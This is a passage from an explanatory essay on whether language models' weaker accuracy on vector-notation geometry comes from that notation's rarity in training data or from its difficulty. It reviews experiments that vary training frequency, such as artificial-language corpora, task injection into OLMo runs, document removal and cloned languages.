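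The error rates also have to be measured on the kinds of text found in the corpus. When Zhou and colleagues tested their classifier for mathematical pages on data like its training data, its F1 score, which combines false matches and misses, was over 90 percent. On research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, an early version averaged 81.8 percent. Changes to its training raised this to 98.8 percent. A classifier for vectors would need similar tests on each source, and recognizing an encoding may well be harder than recognizing mathematics.

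Finally, each training stage needs its own count. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the following sizes for Olmo 3:

| Stage | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion |
| Midtraining and long-document training | 150 billion |
| Post-training, for the whole Olmo 3 family | 45 billion |

If vector geometry were 0.001 percent of the pretraining data and 0.1 percent of the post-training data, there would be about 59 million tokens of it in pretraining and 45 million in post-training. A search of the pretraining data alone would miss nearly half of the total. Tokens from the two stages might also affect the model differently, because post-training comes last and consists largely of worked solutions.

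Reinforcement learning makes counting harder still, because the model learns from solutions it writes itself. It could solve a prose problem about a triangle's area with cross products, or a vector problem with ½ × base × height, and so practise an encoding that the problem didn't use. To count these cases, researchers would need the model's attempts from training as well as the problems in the dataset.

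Even a careful count for one model would give only three frequencies, for prose, coordinates and vectors, to compare with three accuracies. That is too few to tell whether the model does worse on an encoding because it is rare or because it is difficult. Counts for several open models would help if the ratio of vectors to prose differed substantially between their training sets. It may not differ much, because open projects tend to take most of their text from the same public web archive, Common Crawl.

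## What happens when training frequency is changed on purpose

To test whether rarity causes low accuracy, researchers have to train a model more than once, changing how often something appears in the training data and keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible. They have done this with artificial languages, invented tasks and facts, but apparently not with prose and vector geometry.

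### How school curricula link rarity and difficulty

Schools teach vectors late, which suggests that they are both hard and rare in training data. Fewer students reach the later years, so people write fewer worksheets, textbooks and forum posts about the topics taught then.

The table adds invented school years and page counts to the earlier calculation for a model that gets 99 percent of operations right.

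| Way to find an area | School year | Web pages | Operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ × base × height | 7 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 98% |
| Vectors, from three points in a plane | 10 | 200,000 | 8 | 92% |
| Vectors, from three points in space | 12 | 50,000 | 22 | 80% |

Accuracy is lower for rarer methods here, even though frequency has no effect on it, so adding 950,000 pages about vectors in space would leave accuracy at 80 percent.

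A statistical adjustment for difficulty would help if many notations were hard but common, or easy but rare, but a curriculum leaves few of either kind.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. Students post more questions about topics they find hard, which could make a difficult notation fairly common online. Its frequency would then raise the model's accuracy while its difficulty lowered it, so frequency and accuracy might appear uncorrelated.

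### Observing a count and setting it

In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading observed counts can be. They used artificial languages, in which a program can count every event exactly. They generated the text with probabilistic finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states. At each step, the machine either stops or writes a symbol and moves to its next state, with a set probability for each option.

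One of their automata produces two kinds of strings. Some consist only of the letter *a*. The others, such as *baabab*, start with *b* and contain an odd number of *b*'s. To predict where a string of the second kind can end, a model has to track whether the number of *b*'s so far is odd or even. This is the PARITY task. Theory suggests that transformers, the design behind most current language models, have trouble learning it, while strings of *a*'s are easy for them.

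If the automaton rarely produces PARITY strings and a model trained on its output does badly on them, the cause may be too few examples. But PARITY may also be hard for a transformer however often it appears. The two kinds of strings also differ in average length, so changing their proportions changes the mix of lengths in the corpus, which could affect learning too.

The researchers observed the effect of frequency by giving the automaton many different sets of probabilities, generating a corpus from each, and recording how often the target event occurred. They also set the frequency directly by choosing a count and generating corpora with exactly that count. Setting the count removes a selection effect in the observed corpora, where low counts come mostly from automata that tend to produce few target events and may be unusual in other ways.

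Generating random corpora until one has the right count would take far too long for most targets, so the researchers worked out the probability of every possible count and used it to steer the process. Suppose a string contains zero, one or two target events with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a corpus of two strings has to contain exactly two:

0 + 2 events: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

1 + 1 events: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

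2 + 0 events: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

The total is 0.29, so the program picks the three splits with probabilities of about 34, 31 and 34 percent. It then writes each string, adjusting the automaton's probabilities at every step so that the string ends with the chosen number of events.

The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, and measured how far each model's predictions were from the automaton's true probabilities. For both designs, the error curves differed depending on whether the counts were observed or set. As the researchers raised the PARITY count, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. If an encoding is hard for a model in the way PARITY is hard for a transformer, extra training text might also stop helping before the gap closes.

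In random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, the error on a symbol fell as its count grew when the researchers set the count. When they used the counts that occurred naturally, the error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell. The initial rise was misleading because few automata naturally produced such low counts, and those that did were easier to learn.

Here confounding hid the benefit of frequency, whereas the school curriculum would exaggerate it. In a further experiment with a single 40-state automaton, the mismatch between the two estimates also varied from state to state, so no single correction would have worked for all of them. At low counts, the mismatch was around a factor of ten or more for three of the eight states shown, while for another state the two curves were nearly parallel.

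Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested each model design at only one size and present the work as a demonstration of a method, so the results are limited evidence about large language models. Setting the number of target events probably also changes the corpus in other ways, because strings with more of them tend to be longer. Still, if relying on observed counts can give the wrong direction for an effect in a language this simple, the correlations from web text could be too large or too small.

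### When a model has no room for a rare task

More training text may do nothing for a rare task until its frequency crosses a threshold. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derive this from a simplified network that has to learn several tasks but has room for only a limited number of features. Each feature explains part of the variance, or variation, in one task's correct answers. The best use of the available room is to keep the features with the highest utility:

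utility = frequency of the task × variance the feature explains

Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare one 5 percent. Each task has four features, which explain 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 units of variance.

| Variance explained | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.003 |

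A model with room for four features keeps all four from the common task and none from the rare one, because even the weakest common feature (0.059) ranks above the strongest rare feature (0.050). With room for a fifth, the model adds the strongest rare feature, which explains about 70 percent of the variance in the rare task.

The same rule shows what happens when someone changes the frequency and keeps the model at four features:

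| Share of the rare task | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Variance explained in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 6% | 3 | 1 | 70% |
| 31% | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The first threshold is at 1/17, or about 5.9 percent. Raising the share from 1 to 5 percent has no effect, but raising it from 5 to 6 percent has a large one. After that, the share has to grow about fivefold to add one more feature. If encodings behave like this, doubling the amount of vector text in an experiment could have a large effect or none, depending on the starting share.

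In this theory, rarity and difficulty are compatible explanations. A complex task spreads its variance over many features, so each feature has low utility even if the task is fairly common. Making the task rarer lowers all of these utilities further.

The theory also implies that a task's share of the training data matters more than its number of examples. Huang and colleagues trained simplified networks on 32 tasks for 100,000 steps. Training up to ten times as long did not reduce the error, even though the networks saw up to ten times as many examples of every task, including the rare ones.

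The reason is that common and rare tasks compete during training. An example of a rare task adjusts the model slightly in that task's favor, but in a small model, the common-task examples that follow undo the adjustment before the next rare example arrives. A larger model can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they cause only weak adjustments, so the model keeps what it learned from the rare example.

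### Injecting tasks into a real corpus

Huang and colleagues then tested the idea with an injection experiment, inserting new tasks into a real training corpus at frequencies they chose. Using new tasks also avoided the difficulty of counting how often a natural task appears in the corpus.

The researchers picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example has two of these tokens and a label that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", "pony" is one of the two possible labels. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model could not do well on the test by memorizing examples and had to work out the hidden order or arithmetic.

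The OLMo models had 4 million to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The injected tasks had frequencies from 7.8 in a thousand down to 2.4 in a hundred million. At the lowest frequency, training included one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 in a full run.

Models of a given size learned more frequent tasks first. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller models did, and did better on the test pairs. On the addition task, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies went from memorizing the training pairs to solving new ones. Runs of the same model size differed only in how often the task appeared, so these results are good evidence that frequency has a causal effect.

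The spacing of examples also mattered. In one set of runs, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but inserted one in every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the models learned less well when the gaps were long.

Measurements inside the models fit the competition theory. The researchers compared the adjustments caused by ordinary text with the direction that would help the comparison task, using a similarity score on which 0 means unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the score averaged 0.10 and varied a lot, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly 0.

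For geometry, the spacing result means that a total count could miss important differences in how problems are spread over training. A textbook chapter may put fifty vector problems in one document, and then none may appear for a long stretch of training, while prose problems might appear more steadily.

However, the theory assumes that tasks share no features, and Huang and colleagues chose injected tasks that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. Two encodings of one problem probably share many features. For example, the prose and vector versions of the triangle problem both require computing 5 × 12, though only the vector version requires knowing what *i* and *j* mean.

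Sharing features between the tasks would change the predictions considerably. If the rare task's strongest feature were also the common task's strongest feature, its utility would be the sum of its utilities in the two tasks, 0.95 + 0.05 = 1. Even the model with room for only four features would keep it, and would explain 70 percent of the variance in the rare task however rare that task was. Only features specific to the rare encoding would be affected by its low frequency. The theory doesn't predict how much of vector geometry is specific to the encoding in this way.

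### Removing and adding real documents

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed natural text instead of injecting an artificial task. They started from early checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, replaced some of the documents that came next in training, and reran that short stretch.

They looked at simple facts, such as the capital of France being Paris, that a model had first learned during a particular stretch of training. If the model learned that fact from documents that mention both France and Paris, removing those documents should stop it from learning the fact. The table shows the results across both model sizes. The baseline is the accuracy from always giving the most common answer to that type of question.

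| Change | Documents replaced | Accuracy on the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both names | 0.5–4.7% | Fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the baseline |
| Remove documents that mention either name | 17.3–43.7% | Fell far enough to suppress learning completely |
| Add documents that mention both names | 1.3–9.9% | Rose, but not to 100 percent |

Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the effect was specific to the documents. The researchers repeated each run five times, including runs on the original data, because training twice on identical data gave slightly different models.

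Changing the number of relevant documents affected what the models learned, but they could still learn a fact after the most obvious documents were removed, or fail to learn it after more were added. The models may have drawn on earlier training or pieced facts together from several documents. Removing every mention did prevent learning, but that was a much larger change to the data. Even the narrower change was imprecise, because many of the documents with both names didn't state the fact.

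A similar experiment on geometry might find that removing every problem in vector notation from the training data lowers accuracy on such problems but not to zero, since the model could still learn the notation from other kinds of text. That result would show that frequency is one cause of the gap, but not necessarily the only one.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried a smaller change that would work better for studying encodings. They swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions and left the rest of the text unchanged, which reduced the models' gender bias. Researchers could likewise rewrite vector problems as prose within the same documents, so that the model would still see the same problems at the same points in training.

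### Equal frequency, different variety

A model can also fail to use information it has seen often if that information always appeared in the same setting. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, kept the frequency of each fact roughly constant and varied the number of contexts around it. Their facts were 100 pairs of tokens inserted into sequences generated from ten templates. Each fact appeared with between one and nine of the templates. They tested small models on each fact in templates where it had not appeared during training.

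All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates. But in two of the three designs, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates made severe errors in new templates, and longer training did not fix this. In the third design, where the facts always appeared at the same positions, using few templates only slightly delayed learning.

After about 3,000 training steps, models with a medium number of templates per fact did best. Models with more templates learned more slowly but had overtaken the models with few templates by about step 16,000.

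If this carries over to geometry, a model would learn less from a thousand copies of one vector exercise than from a thousand varied ones. Prose geometry may well be more varied than vector geometry, because prose problems can be about fields, ladders and swimming pools. An experiment that added vector text would therefore need to control how varied that text is, or researchers could mistake an effect of variety for one of frequency. The models tested had only four layers and recalled token pairs rather than solving problems, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large language model.

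### Changing the share of an encoding

No published pretraining experiment appears to have kept the problems fixed while varying how often they are written as prose, coordinates or vectors. Fine-tuning GLM4-9B on several answer formats made it more consistent, but how much it had already seen of each format is unknown.

The closest experiment uses cloned languages. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) gave a model two complete sets of tokens for the same English vocabulary and wrote each training sequence in one set or the other. The two clones share no tokens but have the same grammar, meanings and difficulty, so any gap in the model's performance between them must come from the training mix.

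The table shows perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The models in every row except the second trained on 1.2 billion tokens.

| Training data | Most common clone | Rarer clone |
|---|---|---|
| One clone only | 21.9 | – |
| One clone only, with a tenth of the data | 48.4 | – |
| Two clones, 50% each | 26.1 | 26.1 |
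| Two clones, 90% and 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 |
| One clone at 50%, nine at 5.6% each | 24.6 | 33.4 |

With a 90/10 split, perplexity was 32.8 on the rare clone and 22.5 on the common one. This is the clearest evidence that rarity alone can produce a gap between two equally difficult ways of writing the same content.

But the rare clone also benefited from the common one. A model trained on only that tenth of the data had a perplexity of 48.4, and it would have needed about twice as much text to reach 32.8. The benefit can even outweigh a drop in frequency. With ten clones at 10 percent each, perplexity was about 36 on all of them. When one clone rose to 50 percent and the others fell to 5.6 percent each, perplexity on the rarer clones improved to 33.4, although the model was trained on little more than half as much text from each.

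A model seems less likely to learn that the clones are equivalent when they have equal shares of the training text. Matching tokens had almost unrelated internal representations after 50/50 training (a similarity of 0.02), but clearly related ones after 90/10 training (0.28). With a large enough model or long enough training, the 90/10 split gave better results on both clones than the 50/50 split. In those cases, raising the rare clone's share from 10% to 50% would make the model worse at the rare clone, the opposite of what the frequency hypothesis predicts.

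The order of training mattered as well. The researchers compared a run that mixed two clones equally throughout with a run that gave one clone 90 percent of the first half of training and the other 90 percent of the second half. Each clone made up half of the total in both cases, so a count over the whole corpus would show no difference between the runs. With 2.4 billion tokens, perplexity was 23.3 on both clones in the evenly mixed run, compared with 22.8 on one clone and 20.4 on the other in the uneven run.

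Clones are a best case for sharing, because every token in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Vector notation doesn't match prose this way, and it often calls for a different method. But prose and vector problems share numbers and many ordinary words, which the clones did not. When Schäfer and colleagues repeated the work with English and French, the rarer language still benefited from the common one, but the effect of imbalance was inconclusive. They also mainly measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could solve problems.

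### How much exposure later training needs

A model might need only a little pretraining on an encoding if later training can build on it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using arithmetic problems that can have the same structure but different story settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

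The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting. In a second setting, the models saw only the simplest, two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how common these were. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, half of it in each setting.

Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to the second setting when that setting had made up 0 or 0.1 percent of pretraining. When it had made up 1 percent or more, the models learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in that setting. Each model had 128 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt had both the right steps and the right answer.

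This looks like a threshold between 0.1 and 1 percent, above which a rare form needs little pretraining of its own. We shouldn't apply those percentages directly to web corpora, because these models trained only on arithmetic problems. Both settings were also in prose, so the experiment changed the objects in the story and not the encoding. Still, if something similar holds for vectors, reinforcement learning in current models could close much of a gap left by pretraining, as long as pretraining included enough simple vector problems.

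The frequency of a competing form can matter too. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied pairs of sentences such as "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books", which have the same meaning but are not equally acceptable. When they fine-tuned models on text in which the competing form was more or less frequent, the models' preferences shifted as predicted. These are preferences about wording, so they don't show that a model understands the rarer form less well. But if cross products usually follow vector notation in the training data, a model might likewise prefer them when ½ × base × height would be easier.

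### What a direct test would look like

Researchers can't just compare existing corpora that differ in notation, because the differences go unrecorded. Freeburg found two digital copies of the same book, one with 1,714 double hyphens and no em dashes, and the other with 1,730 em dashes and no double hyphens. Researchers would have to change the notation themselves, starting from sources in which it is still intact.

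For geometry, a program could generate many problems and solutions in both prose and vectors. Researchers would then train copies of one model on the same problems, with 10, 50 or 90 percent in vectors and the rest in prose, and test each copy on new problems in both encodings. If frequency causes the performance gap, the gap should shrink at 50 percent and probably reverse at 90. If the gap exists because vectors take more work, some of it should remain at 50 percent and be largest on the problems that need the most operations.

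The researchers would also have to report accuracy in each encoding, not just the gap, because the results with cloned languages suggest that equal shares could close a gap partly by making the model worse at prose. They would need to test several model sizes, because a share of vector text that is too small for a model with 20 million parameters may be enough for one with 4 billion.
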